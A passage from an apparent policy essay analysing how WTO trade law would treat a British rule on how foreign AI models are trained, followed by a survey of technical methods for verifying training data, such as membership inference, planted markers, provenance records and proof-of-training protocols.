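- They negotiated seriously with some countries and not with others. As the WTO recounts in *Understanding the WTO*, Caribbean countries received technical help, money and longer transition periods that the four Asian countries did not get.
- Countries that applied for certification had no hearing, no written reasons and no appeal.

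The judges stressed that they had not ruled that members "cannot adopt effective measures to protect" endangered species.

The United States kept the ban but changed how it worked. Under its revised guidelines, a country could qualify with a different programme that was comparably effective, and individual shipments of turtle-safe shrimp could enter from uncertified countries. It also opened talks with the countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia argued that the ban had to wait until those talks produced a treaty. In October 2001 the Appellate Body disagreed, holding that serious, good-faith efforts to negotiate were enough. The US trade representative, Robert Zoellick, correctly said the ruling "confirms that our sea turtle conservation law is consistent with WTO rules" (quoted by IATP, an American think tank on farming and trade). It was the first time that a ban based on how foreigners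 produce something had survived a WTO challenge.

### Seals, tuna labels and palm oil

The EU's ban on seal products is a closer parallel to an AI rule than the turtle case, because nothing the EU wanted to protect crosses its borders. A sealskin coat is the same whether or not the animal suffered. The EU argued that its citizens found the hunts cruel and did not want to take part in them as consumers. In 2014, in a case brought by Canada and Norway, the Appellate Body accepted this as a matter of public morals. The ban failed only because its exception for Inuit hunts benefited the large, organised hunt in Greenland but in practice was little use to Canadian Inuit. The EU rewrote the exception in 2015 and kept the ban.

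Mexico, meanwhile, had returned to the WTO to challenge American "dolphin-safe" labels. Canneries could sell tuna without the label, but had to meet American conditions to use it. The case depended on the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), which covers mandatory product standards for goods. Third World Network, a development advocacy group, reports that the panel applied a three-part test for a "technical regulation": it must concern an identifiable group of products, set one or more characteristics for them, and be mandatory. *The Tuna-Dolphin Encore* (Trujillo, 2012) considers the decision important partly because it applied the agreement to labels about how a product is made.

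In 2012, the Appellate Body found the American conditions discriminatory because they were strict about nets set around dolphins in the eastern Pacific, where Mexico's fleet fished, but lax about dolphins killed by other methods in other oceans. The United States tightened the rules for other fisheries in 2013. A compliance panel then examined which tuna could carry the label, who had to certify the catch and how companies tracked it (Third World Network). The amended rule failed again in 2015, partly because it required better proof from boats in Mexico's fishing grounds than from boats elsewhere. A third version, which matched the proof required to the risk to dolphins in each fishery, passed at the end of 2018, ten years after Mexico first complained.

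The most recent rulings concern palm oil. EU countries have to meet targets for renewable fuel in transport. When farmers grow fuel crops on existing farmland, food production may move into forests elsewhere, an effect known as indirect land-use change. The EU therefore decided to phase out the contribution of fuels with a high risk of this effect to the targets by 2030. A crop is high-risk if, among other things, more than 10% of its recent expansion has been onto carbon-rich land. By the EU's figures, the share was 45% for palm oil and 8% for soya, so of the two only palm oil was high-risk.

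Malaysia and Indonesia both complained. In March 2024 the panel in Malaysia's case found that the limits were valid but had been designed and implemented in a discriminatory way, according to the FAO (2024), the UN's food agency. The January 2025 ruling in Indonesia's case was similar. Palm Oil Magazine's *WTO Supports Indonesia* (2025) reports that the EU had broken the TBT Agreement by failing to review its data in time. The Jakarta Post's *WTO favours EU over Indonesia on palm oil restrictions* (2025) described the same ruling as an EU win. Both headlines are defensible, but the Post's is closer to the legal result because the EU may keep the policy if it fixes the details. Neither side appealed. The WTO adopted the report in March 2025, and the EU said it would comply (Indonesia at Melbourne).

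The law has therefore moved from nearly prohibiting rules on how imports are made to permitting them under certain conditions. Governments lost these later disputes not merely because they had such rules, but because they favoured some suppliers, demanded more proof from some than from others, relied on old data or refused to accept other ways of reaching the same goal.

### Carbon border charges

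The EU is now testing a process-based rule on a much larger scale, one that covers emissions that cannot be detected in a product such as steel. Since January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have had to account for the carbon dioxide emitted in making these goods and pay a charge linked to the EU's carbon price.

Suppose a Turkish steelmaker emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, the EU carbon price is €75 a tonne and the steelmaker has already paid €20 a tonne at home. Once the EU has phased out free permits for its own producers in 2034, the importer will owe 2 × (75 − 20) = €110 per tonne of steel. Importers without verified figures from the factory have to use default values, so they have a reason to obtain those figures themselves.

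The design follows the shrimp rulings in that the EU assesses each factory rather than its country, and deducts carbon prices the producer has already paid abroad. But it deducts only explicit carbon prices. A country that makes its steelworks install cleaner furnaces gets no credit for that cost, although the charge on its steel falls if the furnaces reduce emissions. A complainant could argue that the EU is again demanding its own type of programme. Russia requested WTO consultations over the charge in May 2025, but no panel has ruled on it. A training rule that recognised only licences, and ignored other ways of paying or protecting authors, would be open to the same objection.

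### Whether a model is a good or a service

All of these disputes concerned goods. The TBT Agreement covers only goods, and services fall under a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). WTO members have discussed whether software sent over the internet is a good or a service since 1998, but have not agreed.

| How the customer gets the model | Agreement that probably applies |
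|---|---|
| Uses a chatbot on a foreign server | GATS |
| Downloads the weights | Unsettled |
| Buys a car or toy with the model inside | GATT and the TBT Agreement |

*Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, argues that treating all generative AI as goods is untenable, and analyses national AI rules mainly under GATS, the WTO agreement on trade in services. That seems right for the most commercially important models, because a chatbot subscriber receives answers and never possesses the model. The English High Court's view that downloaded weights are an "article" concerns a British statute and does not bind the WTO.

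The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade in 2021, and members discussed a concern about it there from March 2022 to June 2023. The TBT Agreement requires members to notify draft technical regulations so that other countries can comment, but notification does not settle which agreement applies. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) examined the Act's bans on certain AI systems and found potential for conflict with both agreements. Sekine (2024), in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, considers the Act difficult to evaluate because the WTO's rules do not suit the technology.

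GATS is more flexible than the GATT. With some exceptions, a member must treat all foreign suppliers alike in every sector. It must also open its market to them and treat them no worse than its own suppliers, but only in the sectors it has listed. Of the 141 national schedules, 84 list at least some computer services and 53 cover the whole sector. A country that never listed these services could discriminate openly in favour of its own chatbots. Britain and the EU have made broad commitments on computer services. Old commitments can cover new technology. In 2009 the Appellate Body held that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings included distribution over the internet, although China had not had that in mind.

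Classification can still change the result. If a model sold as a medical adviser counts as a health service, a commitment on data processing may not help its developer. A general-purpose model is harder to reclassify because it has no single use. In a thesis on AI and trade law, Soprana identifies classification and likeness among the factors that determine how far GATS limits AI policy.

Under GATS, services and their suppliers are alike if they compete, much as goods are. But regulating production methods is more common for services than for goods. States license doctors and accountants according to their training and procedures because customers usually can't judge the service directly, and rules on how auditors conduct audits are widely accepted. A rule on how developers train models is easier to defend when compared with these rules than with a rule on how foreigners catch fish.

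The exceptions in GATS are less helpful to authors than those in the GATT. Article XIV of GATS covers public morals, public order, health and compliance with domestic laws. Its examples of such laws are those on privacy, safety and the prevention of fraud, whereas the GATT's examples include copyright. The GATS list is not exhaustive, so a state may still invoke copyright law, but a rule against training on unlawfully collected personal data would start from a stronger position than a rule about training on novels.

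### An imagined rule

Suppose Britain bans the sale of general-purpose models unless their training data were obtained lawfully by British standards. A company in Texas sells a chatbot trained under fair use, and the United States takes Britain to the WTO. The chatbot runs on American servers, so the panel applies GATS.

The United States might first argue that the rule is a quota of zero. The Appellate Body accepted that argument in 2005, in Antigua's case against American bans on online gambling. The argument is weaker here because Britain would admit any number of models that met the condition.

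The argument about unequal treatment is better. The American chatbot competes with any chatbot trained in Britain, so the two are alike. The rule uses the same words for both, but foreign suppliers would bear nearly all the burden, because most leading models come from the United States and a developer cannot remove data from a finished model without retraining it. Britain could answer that any British developer would bear the burden too, and a panel might accept that. But Britain could not rely on its policy aims at this stage, because the Appellate Body held in 2016 that such aims belong under the exceptions. Japan and Singapore could also complain, since the rule would shut out models that their legislatures had deliberately allowed.

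Britain would then need an exception. The obvious one, for measures that secure compliance with copyright law, would be hard to use because British copyright law does not govern copying in Texas, so the Texan company has broken no British law. Britain would have to argue that it was stopping developers from evading the law by moving abroad. A GATT panel rejected a similar defence in 1990. The European Community had imposed duties on products assembled inside its borders from Japanese parts, to stop companies from getting around its anti-dumping duties. The panel held that the exception covers only measures that enforce an obligation, not every measure that helps a law achieve its purpose.

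Public morals may be the better defence. In 2020 a panel examined American tariffs on Chinese goods, which the United States had justified partly as a response to the theft of trade secrets. The panel accepted that standards of right and wrong about theft and misappropriation could, in concept, count as public morals. The defence failed because the United States had not shown how the tariffs served that aim. Britain's rule is tied much more directly to its aim, since it keeps out the products that Britain considers tainted. Other countries' disagreement would not defeat the argument, because each member may set its own moral standards. But it would look odd for a government to claim a grave moral objection to unlicensed training while still gathering evidence on whether to permit it.

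The rule would also have to be necessary. The United States would propose milder measures, such as honouring authors' opt-outs, disclosing datasets or filtering outputs. Britain could reply that none of them protects an author who never heard of the opt-out. That reply has some merit, because a milder measure shows the rule is unnecessary only if it gives as much protection as Britain has chosen.

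The rule is most likely to fail under the chapeau. Requiring that a model be trained "lawfully by British standards" is almost exactly the demand for "essentially the same" programme that defeated the first shrimp ban. Britain would turn away models from a Japanese developer that might have respected every technical barrier, and from an Indian one that might have paid into a compulsory licence scheme. Exemptions for British firms would make the rule even harder to defend. In the gambling case, the United States persuaded the Appellate Body that its bans were necessary to protect public morals, but lost because American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. Britain would have the same difficulty if it let its own firms go on fine-tuning and selling models that it barred American companies from selling.

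After the United States failed to change its gambling laws, an arbitrator allowed Antigua to retaliate by suspending up to $21 million a year in obligations to protect American intellectual property. A country that won a trade case against a copyright rule might likewise ask for permission to ignore some copyrights from the country that made the rule.

### How Britain could redraft it

| Weakness | Redraft | Dispute that suggests it |
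|---|---|---|
| Only British standards count | Accept any protection of comparable effectiveness, such as paying into a foreign licence scheme | Shrimp, 2001 |
| One unlawful item bars a model | Require reasonable measures to keep out pirated copies and works whose owners have objected | The necessity test |
| Judges the country of training | Judge each developer, so that a careful one can qualify anywhere | Shrimp, 1998 |
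| Exempts some domestic firms | Apply every exemption equally to foreign firms | Gambling and seals |
| Demands more proof from foreigners | Match the proof to the risk that the data are unlawful | Tuna labels |
| Never updated | Set dates for reviewing the evidence and the list of accepted schemes | Palm oil |
| Takes effect at once, without talks | Negotiate with all the main exporting countries; give equal transition periods, written reasons and an appeal | Shrimp, 1998 |

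Britain should also state that the rule aims to prevent unfair competition with authors in the British market, not to correct American copyright law. That would strengthen the link between the rule and British territory, though the Appellate Body has never specified how strong that link must be.

The redrafted rule resembles the reading of the EU's AI Act under which respect for opt-outs is a condition of sale. The Act is therefore safer under trade law than a British licence requirement or the European Parliament's proposed market ban would be, but it also gives authors less protection. A novelist whose work a developer has copied in Singapore could keep it out of the model only by objecting in time, and she would be paid only if some scheme provided a fee. Trade law allows a state to make demands about foreign training, but it favours demands that other countries could meet without copying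 that state's law.

### Clauses on source code

Some newer trade agreements also bar governments from requiring access to a company's source code as a condition of selling its software. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that Britain joined in December 2024, has such a clause, as do the EU's agreements with Japan and with Britain. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada extends the protection to algorithms expressed in the code, but lets regulators and courts demand both for a specific investigation.

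These clauses probably do not protect the training data, because source code is the instructions that programmers write, not the material that a program processes. A regulator could therefore ask for a list of the websites that a developer crawled. But the scripts used to remove opted-out sites are source code, and a regulator might need to see them to check whether they worked. Under a clause like the North American one, it could demand the scripts when investigating a particular company, but could not require them from every developer as a condition of entering the market.

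The clauses bind only the countries that sign them. The United States is not a member of the CPTPP, so a Texan developer cannot rely on it against Britain. Governments have also become warier of the clauses. In October 2023, the United States withdrew its support for one in WTO talks, to leave room for regulating technology companies. In 2021, a tribunal that hears Māori claims against the state found that the CPTPP's version breached the Treaty of Waitangi, and New Zealand later decided to leave such clauses out of its agreements. Māori technology experts had warned that the clause would make it harder to examine biased assumptions in algorithms and training data.

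### A court without judges

A ruling on the imagined rule might never become binding. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, and the ruling cannot take effect while the appeal waits indefinitely. Lawyers call this "appealing into the void". The United States did this in October 2020 after losing the case about its tariffs on Chinese goods, so the panel's remarks on theft and public morals have persuasive value at most.

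The EU, Britain, Japan, Singapore, China and several dozen other WTO members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, so Japan could obtain a binding decision against a British training rule. The United States has not joined. Britain could therefore block an American victory, though only by using a tactic that it and others have been trying to replace. This means the legal tests matter most in disputes between countries that are not home to most of the leading developers.

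### American pressure on EU digital rules

The United States also needs the WTO less than other countries do. Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR), the government's trade negotiator, investigate a foreign practice and impose tariffs if it finds the practice unreasonable.

American pressure on the EU's digital rules has grown since 2025. That February, President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and fines on American technology companies. In August, the EU and the United States agreed to cap tariffs on most European goods at 15%. In the same statement, the EU promised to work on more flexible rules for its carbon border charge, but it did not agree to change its main digital laws. After the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September, Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation. In December,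 the US Trade Representative named European companies that could face fees or restrictions in response, including the French AI developer Mistral.

The threats became more specific in 2026. In June, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital services taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). In July, American lawmakers urged him to investigate the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition, and its Digital Services Act, which regulates online content (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Days later, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Trump announced an investigation into the EU over the fine, said he was considering a tariff (Ingham, 2026, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*), and accused the EU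 of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers (CBS News, 2026, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

In November the USTR (2026) found the practices of 14 economies, including the EU, unreasonable under Section 301. It has proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, with comments due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026)). The findings concern excess capacity in manufacturing, not the digital rules at issue in that quarrel. They show that the United States is willing to use Section 301 against the EU, but not whether it would do so over AI training.

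A strict training rule would give the USTR a plausible reason to propose tariffs, since the rule would fall mainly on American companies and the federal government has already taken the developers' side on fair use in the Manhattan litigation. Other industries would bear the cost. A German carmaker or an Italian cheese producer could lose American sales because of an EU rule protecting novelists, and would presumably complain to its government. Redrafting the rule to satisfy a WTO panel would not prevent this, because the USTR can propose a tariff without a WTO ruling.

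## How an importing state could verify foreign training

Suppose Britain adopts the redrafted rule, and a developer in Texas declares that it kept pirated books and opted-out works out of its training data. A regulator in London has to decide whether to believe it. The regulator can use the model as any customer does, and may be able to download it, but the data, chips and engineers are in another country. The checks available differ mainly in how much help they need from the developer. Some statistical tests need only the finished model, while other checks need the developer's documents, access to its data, or evidence it produced during training.

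### Testing the finished model

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. Training makes a model better at predicting the text it trains on, so a model trained on a novel should predict the novel's sentences slightly better than an otherwise identical model that was not. Researchers usually measure this with the loss, the measure of prediction error that developers use in training.

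A low loss means little by itself, because some prose is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it. A stronger test, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, developed into its standard form, therefore compares the suspect model with others. The tester trains many reference models, some on data that includes the passage and some on data that doesn't, and records each model's loss on it. The result is a likelihood ratio:

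Λ(x) = p_in(L) / p_out(L)

Here x is the passage and L is the suspect model's loss on it. The numerator is the probability density of that loss among models trained on the passage, and the denominator is the density among models not trained on it. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the suspect model was trained on the passage.

Suppose losses on a passage average 2.9 for models trained on it and 3.0 for models that never saw it, and both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the suspect model's loss is 2.85, that result is about 2.7 times as likely for a model trained on the passage as for one that never saw it. This is weak evidence, because about 7% of models that never saw the passage would score at least as well.

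Carlini and colleagues also argued that these tests should be judged by how many real cases they catch when false positives are very rare, rather than by their average accuracy. Most earlier tests did badly by that standard. A court would presumably care about the same measure.

### Results on language models

Several early tests on language models seemed to work well, but many of the experiments compared old text that the model had probably trained on with newer text it could not have seen. Old and new articles differ in subject and vocabulary, so a test could succeed by detecting those differences. *CheckMIABench* (2026) notes that on one such benchmark, a classifier that never queried the model far outperformed the best real test, catching 94.7% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the others.

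In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five tests of whether a text was in a model's training data, using models with up to 12 billion weights. They drew the training texts and the outside texts from the same sources. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a test scores a random training text higher than a random outside text. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. No test exceeded 0.6 except on computer code.

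Duan and colleagues suggest two explanations. Developers usually show a model each text only about once, so each text affects the model only slightly, and ordinary texts share a lot of wording. In the Wikipedia articles that the researchers held back for comparison, on average about a third of the seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data.

All five tests used fairly little compute, so one that used more might have done better. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a likelihood-ratio test that required training more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion weights. For models trained in the usual way, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Of the 1,000 texts that one test flagged most strongly, 713 were in the training data. Repetition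 made detection easier. In one experiment, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten.

Detection is still weak on larger models. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 tests on models with up to 32 billion weights, and the best test reached an average AUC of 0.68. Detection improved with size up to 13 billion weights and then levelled off. When they deliberately used mismatched comparison texts, the AUC of some tests shifted by as much as 0.42, so a careless choice of comparison texts can make a useless test look excellent.

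*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-controlled experiment. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes everything needed to repeat its training runs, including the order of the data. Banaei and colleagues repeated the last 50 billion tokens of one run, for a model with a billion weights. They took 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip, into the training data. The institute's own model had trained on the same data in the same order, without the insertions, so it was an almost perfect reference for comparison.

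Even with this reference, the basic test caught only 3.8% of documents the model had seen once, at a false-positive rate of 1%. A refined version caught 8.8%, or 31.4% with a separate threshold for each type of document. Tests with no reference model were close to guessing. An importing state would have to rely on such tests for most commercial models, because only the developer could supply a close reference.

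The test began to catch most scientific papers when the model had seen them between four and eight times. Membership inference therefore works better on famous texts, which models are also more likely to memorise. It may detect a novel that appears on dozens of websites, but probably not an obscure one that a developer downloaded once.

### What a positive test is worth

A regulator also needs to know how likely it is that a flagged work really was in the training data, which depends on how likely that was before the test. Suppose other evidence suggests that the developer used 10% of a list of 1,000 novels, and a test catches 20% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Of the 100 novels that the developer used, the test flags 20. Of the 900 others, it flags 9. The probability that a flagged novel was in the data is therefore

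20 / (20 + 9) ≈ 69%.

| Share used before the test | True cases caught | False cases flagged | Probability that a flagged work was used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 1% | 69% |
| 10% | 3.8%, as in Banaei and colleagues' basic test | 1% | 30% |
| 10% | 20% | 5% | 31% |
| 50% | 20% | 1% | 95% |

A probability of 69% would in principle satisfy a civil court that asks what is more likely than not, but it falls to 31% if the false-positive rate is really 5%. A negative result is even weaker evidence. The test misses 80 of the 100 novels that the developer used, so the probability that an unflagged novel was used only drops from 10% to about 8%, which is too small a change to clear the developer.

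The last row shows that the test adds little when other evidence already makes the starting probability high. For example, a leaked email showing that the developer downloaded a pirate library would make it high for every book in that library.

### The dispute over false positives

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can establish the false-positive rate of a membership inference test on a commercial model. To measure it, a tester would have to train the same model many times without the disputed work and count how often the test still flagged the work. An outsider does not know the rest of the data or the exact training method, and repeating the training would cost too much.

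Testers have tried to estimate the rate from works that the model cannot have seen. Using newer books brings back the problem with the early experiments, because newer books differ from older ones. Zhang and colleagues show that unpublished drafts, which look like a better comparison, can also fail, because a published book changes the rest of the web in ways that a draft does not. For example, if J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random between Harry Potter and Leo Osborne, a model that never trained on the novels would still score "Harry Potter" as more familiar, because it had trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia entries about him.

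Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, offer a method that they say is guaranteed to limit the share of flagged items that were not in the training data. Such a guarantee normally requires a sample of items that the model was not trained on and that resemble the items under test, and Zhang and colleagues think an outsider cannot obtain one. Their objection seems right for a single book and a closed model. It matters less if the developer randomly kept some similar works out of the training data, because a tester can then count how many of those the test wrongly flags. Banaei and colleagues measured their error rates this way, using documents that a coin flip had excluded from training.

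A developer can also make detection harder. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) found that membership tests weaken considerably when the training text is reworded but keeps its meaning. Removing duplicates from the training data also weakens the tests.

### Testing a whole collection

A picture agency or a newspaper usually wants to know whether a model was trained on its archive as a whole, which is easier to determine than whether it was trained on a single document. Each document gives a weak, noisy signal, but the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of documents, so averaging over 100 documents cuts it to a tenth. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference does work on language models if the tester presents many documents together.

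Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs of documents for an 80% chance of detecting that a model had trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They needed 14 pairs when they used a reference model trained on the same data in a different order. They needed 87, still a small number for a newspaper, when they used an earlier version of the model from before the last stage of training.

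However, the newspaper would need a comparable set of articles that the developer definitely did not use, and few publishers keep one. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found a detectable difference even between training and held-back sets drawn at random from the same blogger's posts. It proposes generating artificial comparison texts, though these may also differ from the real ones. The tests also tend to need the probability that the model gives each word, which a company selling chatbot access may not reveal. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs only the model's text, but the tester must be able to fine-tune the model and compare its answers before and after.

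Researchers working on images have also estimated how much of a collection a developer used. The share can matter legally because the amount of a work used is one of the fair-use factors. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) used an unrelated image generator to create altered versions of the disputed pictures, and treated these as pictures that the suspect model could not have seen. For most of the five models tested, the estimated share was off by less than 10 percentage points on average. Checking 1,000 images took under an hour on one chip. All five models had trained on a well-known public dataset, so the method is still untested on a secret one.

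### Planted markers and recited passages

Owners can avoid the dispute over false positives by hiding a random marker in their work before they publish it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news site hide a random nine-digit number in the code of each article. A model that wasn't trained on the article has at most a 1% chance of ranking the real number among its 10 million most likely, because there are a billion possible numbers. In general, the false-positive rate is at most k/N, where N is the number of possible markers and k is the lowest rank that counts as a hit. The calculation requires no knowledge of the training data, as long as the owner chose the number at random and nothing else on the web depends on it.

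Markers do not help with books already in circulation, and a developer's cleaning software may delete hidden text before training. Some markers are designed to survive such cleaning. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes markers that steer the topic of a passage, and reports an AUC above 0.86 even after someone has paraphrased the whole text.

An owner can watermark text by rewriting it to slightly favour certain randomly chosen words throughout, then check whether a model's answers favour them too. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a way to detect the watermark from the answers alone, but it covers fine-tuning, and its results include strong signals when half of the training data is watermarked. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which 5% was enough. Both shares are far larger than one novelist's share of a general-purpose model's training data.

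The most persuasive evidence that a model was trained on a work, without the developer's help, is that the model can reproduce text from it. A long, distinctive passage is very unlikely to appear by chance, and a judge can read it without understanding statistics. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) shows that text from books can be recovered from some commercial models, though attempts do not always succeed. Reproducing a work can also change the model's legal position, as it did in GEMA's cases.

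Models cannot reproduce most of the text they were trained on. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 texts that their test had correctly identified as training data, and could not recover any with meaningful probability. They estimated that a user would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting the easiest one. A regulator that had only the model to examine would find a rule against unlicensed training nearly impossible to enforce in such cases.

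### Declarations and dataset records

The regulator could instead ask the developer what training data it used. To answer honestly, the developer needs a record of where the data came from and on what terms it obtained them, known as data provenance. Much of that record comes from other people, because developers build on datasets that others have collected, combined and relabelled.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI datasets, examined more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of them and gave the wrong one for more than half of the rest. In a later audit of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets, fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the content in the widely used datasets came from sources that prohibited commercial use. A company that checked the licence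 on each dataset could therefore sincerely declare that its data were clean when most of the content was not.

Permissions also change. In 2024 the group studied about 14,000 websites whose pages appear in common training collections. Within a year, the sites behind 5% of the text in one large collection had used robots.txt to block AI crawlers completely. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the figure was 28%. Whether a developer respected an opt-out can therefore depend on the month it downloaded the page. A useful declaration would need to include the date of each crawl and a copy of the site's instructions at that time, which few older collections preserve.

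These findings make it unfair to treat every false declaration as a lie. They also suggest that an importing state could require developers to keep such records from now on, and deny the benefit of the doubt to those that don't. It could enforce this requirement without statistics.

### Inspecting the data

Checking whether a model was trained on a particular book is much simpler with access to the training data. Before their experiment, Banaei and colleagues searched all 8.3 tebibytes of the Allen Institute's training data for passages of 40 words or more that matched their candidate documents. They removed 156 documents that might have been in the training data. A regulator could search for a list of novels in the same way. The search would give a clear answer even for books that no statistical test would catch, though it would miss heavily reworded copies.

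Courts have relied on this kind of evidence. Ertan and colleagues point out that the ruling in Bartz v. Anthropic rested on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model. American courts can order a company to open its files to the other side, which greatly helps anyone suing there.

Inspection can still be slow and contentious. In the New York Times's case against OpenAI, the company let the publishers' experts search its training data on computers it controlled. In November 2024 the publishers' lawyers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching and that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of the results, apparently by accident. OpenAI disputed their account.

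A UK regulator has no power to search a server in Virginia, but it can make access to the developer's files a condition of sale. The source-code clauses in some trade agreements probably do not prevent this. Inspection on those terms looks like the most practical way to verify foreign training today. Its one serious weakness is that the developer chooses what to show. If an inspector finds no pirated books on a disk, the developer may still have trained on data from a different one.

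### Proofs made during training

To show that a finished model was trained on a particular dataset, the developer has to collect evidence during training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls a protocol for doing this a "proof of training data."

1. Before training, the developer runs every item in the dataset through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code that changes completely if the file changes at all. It combines the codes into a single starting number, or seed.
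2. The seed determines the model's random initial weights and the order in which it will see the data. Changing one comma in one document would produce a different seed and an entirely different order, so the developer cannot pick a convenient starting point or order afterwards.
3. During training, the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals.
4. It gives the verifier the data, the settings and all the checkpoints. The verifier recalculates the seed and confirms the order.
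5. The verifier takes a small sample from each segment of the data and measures how well each checkpoint predicts it. Models briefly overfit to whatever they have just seen, so the checkpoint saved immediately after a segment should show the biggest improvement on that segment.
6. If a segment looks suspicious, the verifier repeats that part of the training and compares the resulting weights with the reported ones.

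The score in step 5 is the model's average loss on held-back text minus its loss on the item. A jump in this score between two checkpoints suggests that the developer trained the model on the item between them. This is membership inference under much better conditions than usual, because the verifier can test the model just after it was trained on the item, before most of the effect has faded.

Choi and colleagues tested the protocol on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by cheating in several ways. In one test, they joined the start of an honest run to the end of a secret one. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of memorizing the earlier data. When they hid the jump by inventing intermediate checkpoints, those checkpoints failed the memorization test. They could also detect when a developer had left out data it claimed to have used.

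Secret additions were harder to detect. The memory test cannot find them because the verifier doesn't know which texts to try. But adding 50% more text from the same source to one segment, or 5% from a different source, moved the weights further than they should have moved, and repeating the segment confirmed the addition.

The new checks need only about 1.3% of the computing used for the original training, plus the computing the verifier uses to repeat segments. That is little enough for a state to require them. But the protocol misses small additions, and Choi and colleagues say it "cannot yet detect copyright violations". A developer could add a few thousand pirated novels to a dataset of billions of items with little risk of detection. The protocol is better suited to a safety regulator that wants to know, for example, how much computing a run used or whether a large share of the data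 concerned hacking.

The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, which developers now use a lot. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so the data do not exist in advance. A dishonest developer might disguise large changes by misreporting a setting. The verifier also needs hardware similar to the developer's and access to the data and weights, which are among the company's most valuable secrets. Few American developers would hand them to a foreign government. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

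### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs might let a regulator check how a developer trained a model without seeing the training data. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic file that shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its inputs. The developer would publish a fingerprint of its dataset, then prove that training on data with that fingerprint produced its model.

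Producing such a proof takes far longer than checking it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds of proving for each training step, and less than a fifth of a second to check the final proof on a laptop. A run of 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours to prove if the steps were proved one after another. These figures are for low-rank adaptation. Updating all the weights would require roughly ten times as much proving per step, and pre-training a large model takes far more computing than fine-tuning one.

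The time needed to certify training is falling quickly. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) can certify a language model in less time than earlier systems needed for one training step of a much smaller model, partly because it certifies the outcome of training instead of every step. Its benchmarks used the dimensions of real models but filled them with artificial numbers, and nobody has yet certified the training of a leading commercial model in this way.

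Even a perfect proof that took little compute would leave gaps that matter for copyright. It would establish which data the developer used, but not whether the developer was entitled to use them, because a pirated novel has a fingerprint just as a licensed one does. The developer could also prove that nothing in the dataset exactly matches a list of opted-out works, but a copy with one altered word would pass. And a customer in London who uses the model through a website cannot tell whether the model answering is the certified one.

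### Where the chips were

A state may also want to know where training took place, which Getty could not prove in its case against Stability AI.

One method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known address sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away, so a server in Dallas could rule out Singapore. A slow network can make the chip seem further away than it is, but the chip can seem closer only if someone has extracted the key. Several servers in different cities can narrow down the area.

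Location verification requires cooperation from the chip's owner and manufacturer, and it works only while the chip is online. It does not reveal what the chip was computing or where the developer stored its dataset. It is therefore much more useful for export controls than for a market-access rule that covers training regardless of where the chips are.

### Disclosure duties and presumptions of use

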